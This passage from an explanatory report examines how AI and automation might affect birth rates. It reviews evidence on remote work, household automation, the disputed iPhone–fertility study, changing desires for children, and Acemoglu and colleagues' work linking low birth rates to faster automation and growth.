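Language models can do at least part of most work that people can do on a laptop at home. Among the fifth of occupations least exposed to AI, Brynjolfsson and colleagues found only two that people could do from home. If AI replaces workers in exposed jobs, it will remove some of the jobs that are easiest to combine with caring for a small child. If the share of remote openings fell by 10 percentage points in the occupations that women work in, and the American estimate applied in reverse, yearly births among these women would fall by about 4 percent.

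Jobs that are highly exposed to AI are not always jobs that can be done from home. Bank tellers, receptionists and filing clerks are highly exposed but mostly have to be on site, so losing these jobs would not reduce remote work. Therapists, lawyers and sales managers can often work from home, and AI can do less of their work because so much of it involves dealing with people. Those jobs would suit parents well, but most require long training or years of experience, which delays the first child.

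Where AI helps workers instead of replacing them, it could make their hours more or less flexible. Adserà mentions software for scheduling work and for monitoring employees. A manager who can check that the work is done may care less about when and where someone does it. But the same software could lead employers to expect answers at any hour, which parents of young children are among the least able to give.

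Remote work may also reduce the number of jobs for beginners, who learn a good deal by sitting next to experienced colleagues. According to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, a study by Peter Lambert and Yannick Schindler found that the spread of remote work explains the fall in junior hiring in AI-exposed occupations. Brynjolfsson and colleagues applied the same method as closely as their payroll data allowed and found that AI exposure still predicted a fall in the junior share of new hires. Fairlie and Wu found some evidence that graduate unemployment in 2026 was higher in occupations that offer more remote work. If Lambert and Schindler are right, remote work helps women in their thirties have a second child but makes it harder for women in their early twenties to find the job they want before having their first.

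### Automating housework and childcare

Adserà describes a 2023 survey in which Vili Lehdonvirta and colleagues asked 65 AI researchers in Japan and the UK how much of 17 household tasks machines could take over. On average they expected machines to be able to do 39 percent of the work within ten years. They put the figure at 44 percent for housework, such as cooking and cleaning, and 28 percent for caring for other people. These are guesses about what will be technically possible, and they don't show how many households will buy the machines.

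Childcare hours matter more for births than housework hours. Childless couples also have floors to clean, so a cleaning robot saves them time too and does little to change the cost of having a child. In the household formula, cutting the time each child takes by 28 percent at no cost raises the number of children from a baseline of 1.67 to 2.05. If the machines cost half the value of the time they save, the number rises to 1.84. Even this smaller gain, about 10 percent, is twice what Aksoy and colleagues expect from an increase in remote work in Japan and South Korea.

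The formula is probably too optimistic here because it assumes that parents can turn every hour saved into an hour of paid work. A baby needs an adult nearby all day. A machine that sterilizes bottles and folds baby clothes may save two hours, but only ten minutes at a time, so the parent still can't go to the office. To limit how much a child sets back a parent's career, a machine would have to look after the child alone for several hours at a stretch. Engineers have built devices for elderly people, and Adserà considers it an open question whether parents would accept similar ones for children, and when they might exist. Most parents would probably want a very long safety record first.

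Software may help sooner with planning. Luo and colleagues describe the mental load of organizing childcare, arranging doctor's appointments and worrying about a child's welfare, on top of a demanding job. Mothers do most of this. An AI agent could take over some of the booking and reminding, which would free few hours but could make a child's early years easier for working parents.

The history of household appliances gives a reason to expect little effect on births. Adserà cites research by the economist Jeremy Greenwood and colleagues, who found that washing machines, vacuum cleaners and other appliances greatly reduced the time American women spent on housework in the twentieth century and helped many of them take paid jobs. Appliances made a family easier to run, but women's pay became a larger part of what a couple gave up by having a child. Economists have also debated whether appliances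 caused some of the baby boom after the Second World War. The Amish, who avoid most modern appliances, also had a baby boom, so other causes were probably more important.

Parents might again use the hours they save to do more paid work. A 2025 study cited by Adserà found that people whose jobs AI complements can end up working longer hours, because each hour produces more and employers can monitor effort more closely. Governments could try to prevent this by taxing AI and shortening the working week, measures Adserà mentions as a possible response if machines replace many workers.

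If the researchers' estimates are right, people would still have to do more than half of the cooking and cleaning and nearly three-quarters of the care in the 2030s. Mothers do most of this work, so even in a home full of machines, most of them would still face most of the career setbacks that come with having a child.

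## Causes of low fertility that automation does not remove

Cheaper childcare, steadier jobs and higher incomes can raise birth rates again only if cost keeps people from having children. Several researchers doubt that cost explains the recent fall.

The decline in American fertility does not look like a response to the career costs of having children. The general fertility rate, the number of births per 1,000 women aged 15 to 44, stayed between 65 and 70 from 1980 to 2007 and then dropped to 54 by 2024. According to *Is the iPhone Birth Control?* (Myers and Hooper, 2026), birth rates fell by 70 percent among teenagers and 47 percent among women aged 20 to 24 from 2007 to 2024. They fell by only 7 percent at ages 30 to 34 and rose by 14 percent at 35 to 39, the ages at which a break from work costs the most pay. Much of the decline was in unintended births. Careers may still have played a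 part, since a 20-year-old who expects a good job has more reason to avoid an early pregnancy.

Kearney and Levine (2025), in *Why Is Fertility So Low in High Income Countries?*, attribute the decline in fertility to "shifting priorities". They argue that parenthood has become less central to people's lives with each generation, because norms have changed and people have more alternatives.

Even if they are right, reducing the time or money that children require could still add births. In the household formula, a couple that comes to value children less, and so spends 40 percent of its full income on them instead of half, has 1.33 children instead of 1.67. Halving the time each child takes still raises the number by half, to 2.0. But the formula assumes that the couple wants children. In some rich countries more than one in five adults will never have any, according to NIDI's *The ambivalent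 childbearing motivations among young adults*. If a fifth of women had none, however little time or money children required, the others would need to average about 2.6 each to bring the TFR to 2.1.

Careers can also lower fertility in a way that saving parents time would not fix. The economic historian Claudia Goldin argues that men often gain from traditional roles, while women often gain from leaving them. Women who doubt that a husband will share the work at home delay having children, sometimes until it is too late. Biology also limits births. *Declining Birth Rates in the US* (Hotchkiss and Partey, 2026) compares women of different generations at the same ages. It finds that the desire for children dropped only in Generation Z, but medical difficulty in having them has increased among all women since the baby boomers.

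### The iPhone and American births

Myers and Hooper argue that smartphones caused a large part of the fall in fertility. From June 2007 to February 2011, Apple sold the iPhone in the United States only through AT&T, and the phone was of little use where AT&T had no mobile data network. They compared 914 counties where the network reached more than 90 percent of residents with 1,399 where it reached fewer than 10 percent. Because pregnancy lasts nine months, they treated 2008 as the first year the phone could have affected births.

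Teenage birth rates fell by 26.0 percent between 2007 and 2011 in the covered counties and by 13.8 percent in the uncovered ones. But about two-thirds of people in the average covered county lived in urban areas, compared with 28 percent in the average uncovered one, and births may have been falling faster in cities for other reasons. Myers and Hooper corrected for this in two ways. One method gives more weight to uncovered counties that resemble the covered ones in race, urban share and voting. The other, synthetic difference-in-differences, weights the uncovered counties so that their combined birth rate moved in parallel with that of the covered counties before the iPhone's release.

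| Age | Effect on births, matching on population | Effect on births, matching on earlier trends |
|---|---|---|
| 15–19 | −4.5% | −8.0% |
| 20–24 | −3.2% | −6.6% |
| 25–29 | −1.0% | −1.3% |
| 30–34 | −2.7% | −3.6% |
| 35–39 | −1.4% | −1.3% |
| 40–44 | −6.4% | −2.5% |

In the middle column, the estimates for ages 25–29, 35–39 and 40–44 could be due to chance. Myers and Hooper found no effect among Black women, which they find hard to explain. They estimated how many births there would have been nationally without the iPhone by scaling the effects to each county's coverage. The general fertility rate fell by 6.2 births per 1,000 women between 2007 and 2011, and they attribute 2.1 to 3.2 births of that decline, or 33 to 52 percent, to the iPhone. The same effect would be 14 to 21 percent of the full decline of about 15 births per 1,000 women by 2024, but smartphones spread much further after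 2011 and may have had a larger effect by then.

Myers and Hooper's best evidence comes from Verizon and Sprint, two phone companies that had data networks but no iPhone in 2008 and 2009, and no Android phones until late 2009. The researchers report that coverage by these companies had no effect on births among women under 25 in those two years. By 2011, after Android phones had reached both networks, teenage births were falling faster in the areas the two companies covered.

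The main objection is that very few people owned an iPhone. In *A simple reason for skepticism about the iPhones/fertility link* (Marginal Revolution, 2026), the economist Tyler Cowen puts the share of American adults with one at 1.6 percent in 2008, 3.6 percent in 2009 and 5.5 percent in 2010. Myers and Hooper respond that ownership was higher among the young and that a phone also affects the owner's friends, since couples can't meet at a party that never happens. In a 2011 survey, 12 percent of women and 13 percent of men aged 20 to 24 had an iPhone. From this they calculate that 27 percent of randomly formed couples in covered counties included an owner. Births to those couples would have had to be 14 to 37 percent lower to produce the estimated effect.

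The same arithmetic is much less plausible for the first two years. When Myers and Hooper stop the data at 2009, births at ages 20 to 24 are still about 4 percent lower in covered counties. At Cowen's ownership figures, only about 6 percent of randomly paired couples there would have included an iPhone owner, and those couples would have needed about 70 percent fewer births to account for the gap. If young adults were twice as likely as other adults to have an iPhone, couples with an owner would still have needed about 36 percent fewer births within two years of the launch. Effects on friends can't easily make up the difference, because so few people had the phone.

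Demographer Jenn Dowd makes the fullest case against Myers and Hooper's design in *Did the iPhone Cause the Baby Bust?* (2026). She points out that AT&T built its network in richer, more densely populated places, which the 2008 housing crash hit harder. Matching on population gives a few unusual counties so much weight that the 1,399 uncovered counties have an effective sample size of only 77. When Myers and Hooper applied that method to false launch dates before 2007, the largest false effect exceeded the estimated first-year effect of the actual launch in five of six age groups. Dowd also considers the Sprint results at ages 20 to 24 significant, while Myers and Hooper call them null. She would find the claim more convincing if AT&T coverage turned out not to predict other local outcomes, such as foreclosures.

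*My take on that iPhone fertility paper* (Sex, Drugs and Economics, 2026) adds two changes that may have affected cities and rural areas differently: slower Hispanic immigration and, from 2009, easier access to the morning-after pill for 17-year-olds.

Myers defended the study in *America's Most Effective Birth Control Wasn't a Policy. It Was a Phone* (ProMarket, 2026), relying mainly on the Verizon and Sprint results. She also noted that births kept falling after the recession ended. That is a good reason to doubt that the recession caused the whole national decline, but it doesn't show that the recession affected covered and uncovered counties equally up to 2011.

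Myers accepts that the study's design can't show how the phone reduced births. She suspects that it reduced the time young people spent together. American teenagers spent 141 minutes a day with friends in 2003 and 43 in 2024, but Dowd notes that the figure hardly changed during the years of the study. The share of teenage girls who had recently had sex was about the same in the late 2010s as in 2002, while contraceptive use rose from 84 to 94 percent. Increased contraceptive use explains the fall in teenage births better than less time with friends does, at least in those years.

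Smartphones have probably reduced births somewhat since they became common among young people, but the estimate that they caused a third to a half of the decline from 2007 to 2011 is too large to rely on. *New paper on the iPhone and fertility* (Marginal Revolution, 2026) notes that the study behind this estimate can't show whether women had fewer children or had them later. Brown (2026), in *The Smartphone Theory of Birth Rate Decline Still Doesn't Hold Up*, asks whether anyone should mourn a drop in unintended births to teenagers.

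### Whether people still want children

Surveys show that people in rich countries want fewer children than they did a decade ago. *Falling Fertility* (Fernández, Berniell and Onofri, 2026) reports that the average ideal number of children fell from 2.42 to 2.31 between 2012 and 2022. Over roughly the same decade, the share of people who planned to have a child in the next three years fell from 28 percent to 21 percent.

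The three economists used two international surveys, each carried out twice about ten years apart, to divide these declines among changes in attitudes. In a calculation of this kind, an attitude accounts for a lot if many people changed their minds about it and if it makes a large difference to how many children they want. Suppose the share of people who think a fulfilled life requires children fell from 50 to 40 percent, and those who think so were 20 points more likely to plan a child. The change would then account for 2 of the 7 points lost. (These numbers only illustrate the method.)

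Fernández and colleagues found that the belief that women or men need children for a fulfilled life changed most over the decade. This change also contributed most to the fall in fertility intentions, above all among less-educated women. The growing views that children interfere with their parents' freedom and that mothers of young children can work also stood out. The second mattered most among graduates. Changes in how couples divide housework and greater conflict between work and family contributed little.

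This last result counts against the idea that automation could reverse the fall in births by easing the conflict between work and family. But it concerns change over one decade, and that conflict could have kept births low throughout, in which case reducing it would still help. The direction of causation is also uncertain, because people who have decided against children may come to believe that nobody needs them.

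Kearney, Wilson and Barson (2026), in *Marriage, Children, and Life Priorities*, surveyed nearly 8,000 American adults and asked them to judge invented lives whose details varied at random. Never-married, childless respondents aged 25 to 34 thought a fulfilling relationship, a fulfilling career, ample money and owning a home would each add much more to life satisfaction than children would. They thought children would make life worse for someone without a fulfilling relationship. Parents who had married rated children positively, either because people who want children are more likely to have them or because having them changes people's minds. If an AI boom raised the childless group's pay, it would give them more of something they already rank above children, and they might well spend the money on a home first.

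### The low-fertility trap

In the 2000s the demographers Wolfgang Lutz, Vegard Skirbekk and Maria Rita Testa proposed that very low fertility could sustain itself. They suggested that once a country's total fertility rate falls below about 1.5, three mechanisms may push births down further.

Low fertility can reduce future births through three mechanisms. The demographic mechanism is that fewer girls born today means fewer mothers in 30 years. The sociological mechanism is that young people who grow up among small families come to think of one child or none as normal, and then have fewer children themselves. The economic mechanism depends on the gap between the income young people expect and the standard of living they grew up with. Small families can spend a lot on each child, which raises that standard, while an aging population raises taxes and may slow growth. Young adults who feel poorer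 than they expected to be postpone having children.

The demographic mechanism is certain, but it reduces the number of births and leaves the TFR unchanged. The evidence on ideal family size is mixed. The Institute for Family Studies' *Six Myths and Truths About Fertility in the West* puts desired fertility in almost all developed countries at 2.0 to 2.2 children, far above actual fertility. Ideals have since fallen in some places, including countries that were not below the threshold. INED's *People in France want fewer children* reports that ideal and intended family sizes are both falling in France, where women born in 1980 had 2.1 children on average. France has not had decades of very low fertility from which people could have learned to want small families.

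The total fertility rate has risen back above 1.5 in some countries. Czechia's rose from 1.13 in 1999 to 1.83 in 2021, and Germany's from about 1.25 in the mid-1990s to about 1.6 in 2016. Both recovered partly because women stopped postponing births, and both have since dropped below 1.5 again. South Korea's rate has stayed below 1.5 since the late 1990s and has fallen to about 0.8. This decline fits the hypothesis, but it would look the same if the original causes of low fertility had kept getting stronger.

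Automation could weaken the economic mechanism of the low-fertility trap. If each pensioner receives half a worker's wage, pensions take 17 percent of pay when there is one pensioner for every three workers and 33 percent when there are two. That increase cuts take-home pay by a fifth. If robots raised wages by 25 percent, take-home pay would return to its earlier level, even with pensions rising in step. Huang Kuangshi, a researcher at a Chinese state population institute, asked in an article that Worldcrunch translated around 2017 whether China needed to worry about the trap at all if robots replaced workers on a large scale. Robots could make the consequences easier to bear, but they would not increase the number of mothers or change how many children young people see as normal.

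### Dating apps and AI companions

AI could also affect whether people find a partner. Dating apps use algorithms to choose which profiles people see, and researchers have measured some effects of online dating. Adserà cites a 2017 survey by Michael Rosenfeld and colleagues, who found that since 2013 American couples had met online more often than in any other way. In Germany, Gina Potarca found that highly educated women married at lower rates than other women when they met partners offline, but at higher rates when they met them online. Another study found that couples who met online shared routine housework more equally, especially when the wife had little education. If Goldin is right about the mismatch between men and women, a tool that helps women find men who will share the work could raise births.

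Dating apps have also made people more likely to pair with someone of similar education, and Adserà expects better algorithms to reinforce this. Two graduates with good jobs may delay children but can afford them, while people with less education may struggle to find a partner at all. None of these studies measured births, and people who look for a partner online may be keener to marry than others. Even with apps, Kearney and colleagues found a widespread view that dating is exhausting and offers limited choice.

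AI companions are chatbots that act as a friend or romantic partner, and claims about their effect on births are still conjecture. Daniel Hess, who campaigns for higher birth rates, argues in the Institute for Family Studies' *What Will Artificial Intelligence Do to Birthrates?* that contraception, television and smartphones each lowered births by changing how people live, and that AI companions are likely to do the same. Hess also quotes the sociologist Alice Evans, who describes a possible future in which AI cuts graduates' pay while companions offer "affection on demand". Young people would then have less to offer a partner and less reason to look for one.

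The fall in entry-level hiring gives some support to the economic half of Evans's argument, as does the marriageable-men argument if young men lose most, but so far young women hold more of the exposed jobs. If 5 percent of young adults gave up looking for a partner because of a chatbot, births would fall by at most about 5 percent, or 0.08 children per woman at a total fertility rate of 1.6. The fall would be smaller if some of them would have stayed single anyway. Teenagers now spend so little time with friends that AI companions may mostly replace other screen time.

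Hess also lists what optimists hope for, including AI that is better at matchmaking, robots that do the housework, and chatbots that persuade people to have children, which one commentator on X says is already happening. Better matchmaking is the most promising of these, because many single Americans say they want to marry but lack a suitable partner. A matchmaker that brought couples together two years earlier would give them more time to have a second child. But dating app companies earn money from people who are still looking, so they have little reason to build one.

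More free time could raise or lower fertility. A parent who works 20 hours a week instead of 40 loses less pay by having a child, but the child still takes up evenings and weekends, and people who value their freedom mind that more when they have better things to do. AI that produces endless games, films and conversation would make free time harder to give up, even as shorter working hours reduced the lost pay. The best available evidence on free time comes from the American lottery winners, most of whom had children sooner rather than having more children.

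## Whether a shortage of young workers speeds up automation

Low birth rates could speed up automation. When few young people enter the workforce, firms have to pay more to hire them, and machines that do the same work become cheaper by comparison. If the machines raise output enough, a country with few births could end up about as rich as it would have been with more workers.

A warehouse that can pay a packer $40,000 a year or rent a packing machine for $45,000 will hire the packer. If a shortage of young workers pushes the wage up to $50,000, it will rent the machine instead, and engineers will have more reason to design a better one. But a shortage of workers can also slow technology down. A company developing a headset that helps packers find items faster may drop the project if there are fewer packers to use it. In economists' terms, scarce labor encourages inventions that save labor,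 such as the packing machine, and discourages inventions that complement it, such as the headset.

Economic historians have used labor scarcity to explain why the United States mechanized faster than Britain in the nineteenth century, and why Britain industrialized first. *Baby Busts and Growth Booms* (Acemoglu, Autor and colleagues, 2026) cites studies of more recent events. American farms mechanized more after the government stopped admitting Mexican farm workers, and French regions that lost more soldiers in the First World War later produced more patents for labor-saving technology.

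In a 2022 study, Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo tested whether a shortage of young workers speeds up the adoption of robots. Younger people do more of the physical work that industrial machines can take over, so firms with an aging workforce should automate sooner. They found that countries, and local labor markets within the United States, that aged faster adopted robots and other automation more quickly. The effect was largest in industries that employ many young and middle-aged workers, as the theory predicts. If they are right, South Korea's low birth rate is one reason it has so many robots.

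### How scarcity could raise output

Buying machines does not guarantee that they make up for the missing workers. In the model that Acemoglu and colleagues use, machines and young workers divide a list of tasks between them, while older workers manage. Output is

Y = [θ·(K/θ)^β + (1 − θ)·(L/(1 − θ))^β]·H^(1 − β)

Here θ is the share of tasks that machines do, K is capital, L is the number of young workers, H is the number of older workers, and β, which lies between 0 and 1, measures how easily one task can substitute for another. Automating one more task crowds young workers into fewer tasks, so an additional young worker adds less to output. Developers keep automating until the gain from automating one more task falls to the cost of doing so.

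The table shows what happens when the number of young workers falls by a fifth. It assumes that β is 0.5, that there are four units of capital for each young worker, and that developers start by automating half of the tasks. These numbers are illustrative.

| | Young workers | Tasks automated | Output | Young workers' wage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 100 | 50% | 100 | 100 |
| Fewer workers, same machines | 80 | 50% | 96.5 | 112 |
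| Fewer workers, more automation | 80 | 54% | 97.8 | 108 |

In this example, more automation makes up a little over a third of the lost output. Acemoglu and colleagues show that total output rises when workers become scarce only if 1 percent more automation lowers the value of an additional young worker by a larger percentage than it lowers the value of automating further. In the example, it lowers the first by 0.5 percent and the second by 1.5 percent, so total output falls.

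In the model, losing workers can make an economy larger because developers receive only part of the value that a new machine creates, and so develop too little. A shortage of workers pushes development closer to the best level, giving firms better machines than they would otherwise have had. If developers received the whole value, losing workers would always leave a country with less to consume in total.

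### Birth rates and output since 1950

Acemoglu and colleagues then looked at whether the response has been strong enough in practice. For countries, they estimate

change in log GDP per worker, 1970–2020 = α + β × (birth rate in 1950) + γ × (conditions in 1970) + error

where β is now the effect they want to measure. The birth rate is births per 100 people, and GDP per "worker" is GDP divided by the number of adults aged 20 to 70, whether or not they have jobs. The conditions in 1970 are GDP per worker and the numbers of people aged 20 to 45 and 45 to 70. The sample leaves out countries with fewer than a million people, tax havens such as Ireland and Singapore, and countries in crisis such as Syria.

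They use birth rates from 20 years earlier because the size of a workforce is partly a result of growth. Booming places attract migrants, and people live longer where incomes are high. Births in 1950 can't have been a response to growth after 1970 unless parents foresaw growth that the data of the time couldn't have predicted.

Within the United States, they compare 722 commuting zones, areas where most residents both live and work. They measure average weekly wages in each zone, adjusted for changes in workers' age, sex, race and education.

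Across 107 countries, a birth rate 1 point lower in 1950 was associated with GDP per worker 23 log points (about 26 percent) higher in 2020. The gap opened only when the smaller generations reached working age. It was about 22 log points after they had been in the workforce for 20 years and 29 after 40 years.

The American birth rate in 1950 was 1.6 points lower than Mexico's. Acemoglu and colleagues calculate that this difference accounts for 74 percent of the gap in growth between the two countries from 1970 to 2020.

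### Why the quoted effects differ

The NBER puts the effect of a 1-point lower birth rate at 23 log points for countries and 15 for American wages, while the paper's introduction gives 26.8 percent for countries. The table shows the main estimates in log points.

| Comparison | Gain in GDP per worker or wages | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 107 countries, birth rate in 1950, growth 1970–2020 | 23 | 11 |
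| The same comparison in the paper's main chart | 27 | 11 |
| The same, with more weight on populous countries | 36 | 15 |
| Countries, two 25-year periods | 22 | 5 |
| US zones, birth rate in 1940, wages 1960–2020 | 15 | 4 |
| The same, with every zone counting equally | 5 | 1 |
| US zones, birth rate in 1950, wages 1970–2020 | 8 | 2 |

The figures of 23 and 27 log points (0.23 and 0.268 in the original) come from the same equation with the same controls. They most likely differ because they use different samples. The 107 countries are those with data on education and cities as well as GDP, and the chart probably includes more countries. The gap is much smaller than the margin of error, so it doesn't affect the conclusions. The "26.8 percent" in the introduction should be 26.8 log points, or about 31 percent.

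MIT's *Why falling birth rates haven't slowed economic growth* (2026) reports 22 percent after 40 years and 29 percent after 60. These are the 22 and 29 log point estimates above, but it counts the years from birth rather than from the start of working life.

A lower birth rate affects American wages less than national GDP per worker because it reduces the number of workers less. Thirty years after the smaller generation starts work, a 1-point lower birth rate cuts the workforce by about 16 percent across countries but only 7 percent across commuting zones. Differences in birth rates between American regions fade much faster than differences between countries.

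The American estimates also depend heavily on the largest cities. The 60-year effect falls from 15 log points to 5 when all zones have equal weight. The July 2026 version of the paper gives identical weighted and unweighted figures for the two 30-year periods, which is probably a copying error.

### Total output

A 1-point lower birth rate in 1950 reduced the working-age population in 2020 by about 25 log points, roughly offsetting the gain in GDP per worker. Acemoglu and colleagues therefore find almost no relationship between birth rates in 1950 and total GDP in 2020.

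The economics blogger Noah Smith objects that the estimate is too imprecise to show that total GDP was unaffected. The standard error is 13 log points, so the data are consistent with anything from a loss of about 25 log points to a gain of 26. Labor receives about 60 percent of GDP, so a 25-log-point loss of workers with no change in capital or technology would lower GDP by about 15 log points. The 50-year estimate is therefore consistent with both a full recovery and no recovery.

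The estimates for two 25-year periods are more informative. In these, a 1-point lower birth rate is associated with total GDP 13 log points higher (standard error 6), or 7 log points higher (standard error 7) when countries are compared with others on the same continent. A large loss of GDP therefore looks unlikely. But Acemoglu and colleagues put more weight on the long-run estimates, because the shorter ones assume that the effect builds up at a steady pace.

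### Signs of a technological response

If the workforce shrank but total GDP did not, something else must have raised output. Thirty years after the smaller generation starts work, the missing workers alone would lower GDP by 9.6 log points. Acemoglu and colleagues find that total factor productivity, the part of output not explained by the amounts of labor and capital, was 15 log points higher by then, more than enough to offset the loss.

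This evidence is weaker than it looks, because economists calculate total factor productivity by subtracting the contributions of labor and capital from GDP growth. Better government, more trade or anything else that made countries with low birth rates grow faster would therefore show up in it. The capital stock also rose in these countries, contrary to the standard growth model, in which a smaller workforce attracts less investment. But the estimates for capital and for productivity in 60 American industries are noisy.

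Patents are more direct evidence of labor-saving invention. The table shows how the mix of new patents changes over 20 years with a 1-point lower birth rate. Changes are in percentage points of all patents, with standard errors in brackets.

| Type of patent | Countries | US commuting zones |
|---|---|---|
| From labor-intensive industries | +11 (7) | +7 (6) |
| Information and communication technology | +10 (4) | +14 (5) |
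| Automation | +7 (9) | +7 (5) |

All six estimates point in the expected direction, but only those for information and communication technology are clearly distinguishable from chance. The true effect on automation patents, the category that fits the theory best, could easily be zero. Where a company files a patent is also weak evidence of where firms use the patented machine, as Acemoglu and colleagues acknowledge.

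They also report that American regions with low birth rates shifted jobs from labor-intensive industries to research-intensive ones. The figures in their appendix show the opposite, most likely because someone switched two column headings. Countries with lower birth rates did export relatively more high-tech goods.

Other explanations do not fit the data well. Women's employment rose less in countries with lower birth rates, which is evidence against the idea that having fewer children freed women to take paid jobs. Better schooling in smaller generations would explain only a small part of the rise in wages. In American regions with a 1-point lower birth rate, the share of younger adults with a college degree rose by about 2 points more, which would raise wages by only about 1.5 log points out of a total gain of more than 10.

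### Military and civilian deaths

A falling birth rate makes a population both smaller and older. To find out which change matters for automation, Acemoglu and colleagues compared 31 countries by their losses in the Second World War. Soldiers were mostly young men, so military deaths left a country's population older as well as smaller. Civilian deaths occurred at all ages and reduced the population without changing its age mix much.

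For each 1 percent of the 1935 population that died in military service, GDP per person in 1985 was 9.1 log points higher. For each 1 percent that died as civilians, it was 3.6 log points lower, though that figure could be due to chance. Neither kind of loss was clearly related to growth between 1905 and 1935. The researchers conclude that a shortage of young workers, not a smaller population as such, leads firms to adopt labor-saving machines.

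The sample is very small, and the result depends on a few countries with heavy losses. In the 18 countries with data on age, the gain from military deaths drops to 4.5 log points with a standard error of 2.5. Germany and Japan lost many soldiers and then grew exceptionally fast while rebuilding, for reasons that had little to do with their workers' ages. Military deaths also left more women than men, and if more of those women took paid jobs, output per person would rise without any new machines. The comparison supports the theory but would not be convincing on its own.

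### Whether birth rates are the real cause

Countries with low birth rates in 1950 differed from others in many ways that could have made them grow faster. Smith's main objection is that the effect shrinks as Acemoglu and colleagues account for more of these differences. The table gives the gain, in log points, from a 1-point lower birth rate, with standard errors in brackets.

| Controls added to the basic ones | Countries, 50 years | Countries, two 25-year periods | US zones, 60 years |
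|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23 (11) | 22 (5) | 15 (4) |
| Education | 17 (11) | 18 (5) | 12 (3) |
| Region | 17 (12) | 15 (6) | 13 (3) |
| All | 4 (12) | 11 (6) | 7 (2) |

With every control included, the 50-year effect across countries almost disappears. Acemoglu and colleagues reply that with so few countries, the data can no longer separate the effect of birth rates from everything else. But the estimate fell by more than 80 percent while the standard error barely changed. If their explanation alone were right, the standard error should have grown a lot and the estimate should have stayed roughly the same. It looks more likely that education and region explained part of the original effect. The country estimates are also weak when the researchers use the logarithm of the birth rate instead of its level.

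Smith adds that the study has no measure of institutions, such as courts and property rights, which Acemoglu has long described as the main cause of economic development.

The American results hold up better, since the effect remains clear with all controls. Smith doubts them because of migration within the country. Boston and San Francisco had low birth rates in 1940 and later became centers of technology. Talented people moved there from places like Gary, Indiana, and research firms followed them, which would have made wages in Boston grow faster whatever its birth rate. A company in Boston can also install its robots in Gary, so an invention prompted by a shortage of workers in one city may not raise wages there.

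The adjusted wages are meant to deal with this by holding education constant, but two graduates can differ greatly in talent. The effect is three times as large when big cities are given more weight, which fits Smith's account. So does the drop in the effect when Acemoglu and colleagues allow regions that started with different industries to grow at different rates. Over two 30-year periods, it falls from 11 log points to 7, or from 8 to 3 with all the other controls included. But birth rates do not predict wage growth before the babies reach working age, which counts against the idea that these cities were already pulling ahead. Clustering that began around 1970 could also produce that result, though, and Smith cites work by the economist Enrico Moretti that dates the divergence between American regions to about then.

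### The conflict over wages

Smith also finds the paper hard to reconcile with Acemoglu's earlier work. In 2017 Acemoglu and Restrepo found that robots lowered wages in the American regions that adopted them. Acemoglu has since warned that AI could push wages down without raising productivity much. If automation does that, it can't make up for an aging population.

The two sets of results may be compatible, because firms buy machines for different reasons. The robot studies measure the effect of machines that firms bought because they had become cheaper or better, whether or not a region was short of workers. Those machines compete with existing workers. The baby-bust study measures the combined effect of a shortage of workers and the machines that firms buy in response. In the illustrative model above, scarcity raises young workers' pay by 12 percent and automation reduces that gain by 4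 points, so they still earn 8 percent more than before the shortage.

AI is spreading mainly because it is improving quickly, and it reaches countries whether or not they are short of workers. The wage gains that followed past baby busts are therefore a poor guide to AI's effect on wages, even if AI fills the gaps in the workforce.

The estimates also differ in size. In 2024 Acemoglu predicted that AI would raise total factor productivity by less than 0.53 percent over ten years. The baby-bust study's 15 log points over 30 years come to about 5 per decade, roughly nine times as much. Acemoglu's forecast predates much more capable AI systems and may well prove too low, but if it is right, AI alone will not match the response of past decades.

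### Studies that found the opposite

Several other economists have found that aging slows growth. Nicole Maestas, Kathleen Mullen and David Powell (2023) compared American states between 1980 and 2010 and found that a 10 percent rise in the share of people aged 60 and over lowered GDP per person by about 5.5 percent. Acemoglu and colleagues reproduced this result, but the effect shrank by about a third and could be due to chance when they left out Alaska, Hawaii and Washington, DC. It was close to zero when they instead removed the controls for each state's mix of industries.

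The criticism applies in part to the baby-bust study's own results, which also change a good deal with industry controls, but in the other direction. Adding the controls weakens the benefit of low birth rates. The two studies also measure different things. Maestas and her coauthors measure the effects of a growing older population over ten years, while the baby-bust study follows a shortage of young people over several decades. A state could lose output when its baby boomers retire and gain later from the machines that firms install.

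Fumio Hayashi (2025) studied 52 countries where birth rates had fallen and life expectancy was high by 1990. In these countries, a higher ratio of older to younger adults went with slower growth. Acemoglu and colleagues repeated the analysis and estimated that growth was about 0.35 percentage points a year lower where the ratio was 10 percent higher. They argue that Hayashi should have compared GDP growth with the change in aging rather than its level. When they do this, the relationship disappears.

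The right comparison depends on why aging matters. Hayashi argues that young people do research, so a country with few of them would invent less every year for as long as it stayed old. Growth would then depend on the level of aging. Acemoglu and colleagues respond that young people are more likely to do physical work that machines can replace. Both could be true, since some young people do research and others do physical work. The effect on research matters more in countries that invent technology than in those that import it.

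Acemoglu and colleagues also added Hayashi's measure of aging to their own equations, and the estimated benefit of low birth rates stayed at 22 log points. Smith lists other studies that conflict with their findings, including a 2019 study of OECD countries by Yunus Aksoy and coauthors, which linked low population growth to slower economic growth. Neither these studies, which mostly cover shorter periods, nor the baby-bust study settles the question.

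### Birth rates with no precedent

Even if low birth rates sped up automation in the past, today's are much lower. Smith quotes Fernández-Villaverde, who argues that the data contain nothing like the present. A statistical analysis would count total fertility rates of 1.56 and 0.75 both as low, but if two countries started with equal populations, after a century the one at 0.75 would have only about one-eleventh as many people as the one at 1.56.

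The main estimates use birth rates from 1950 and 1975, when no country had a birth rate nearly as low as South Korea's current 0.46 births per 100 people. Acemoglu and colleagues partly address this by looking at the countries that Hayashi studied, where birth rates were already low by 1990. In those countries, the benefit of a lower birth rate was 21 log points, almost the same as in the full sample. But they accept that future declines will be faster than any they could study, particularly in China.

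MIT expects China's working-age population to fall from a peak of 1 billion to about 300 million by 2100. With labor's share of GDP at 60 percent, a loss of that size would cut total output roughly in half if nothing else changed. To make up for it, productivity would have to double by 2100 on top of its normal growth, or grow almost 1 percentage point faster every year. That is about twice the yearly gain that Acemoglu and colleagues link to a 1-point lower birth rate.

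The response may also be weaker where wages are low. The recent fall in fertility has been concentrated in low- and middle-income countries, according to the abstract of Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick's paper, as posted on Marginal Revolution. If a packer earns $5,000 a year, even a large pay rise will not make a $45,000 machine worth renting. Falling machine prices would matter more there than a shortage of workers.

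### Where the machines can work

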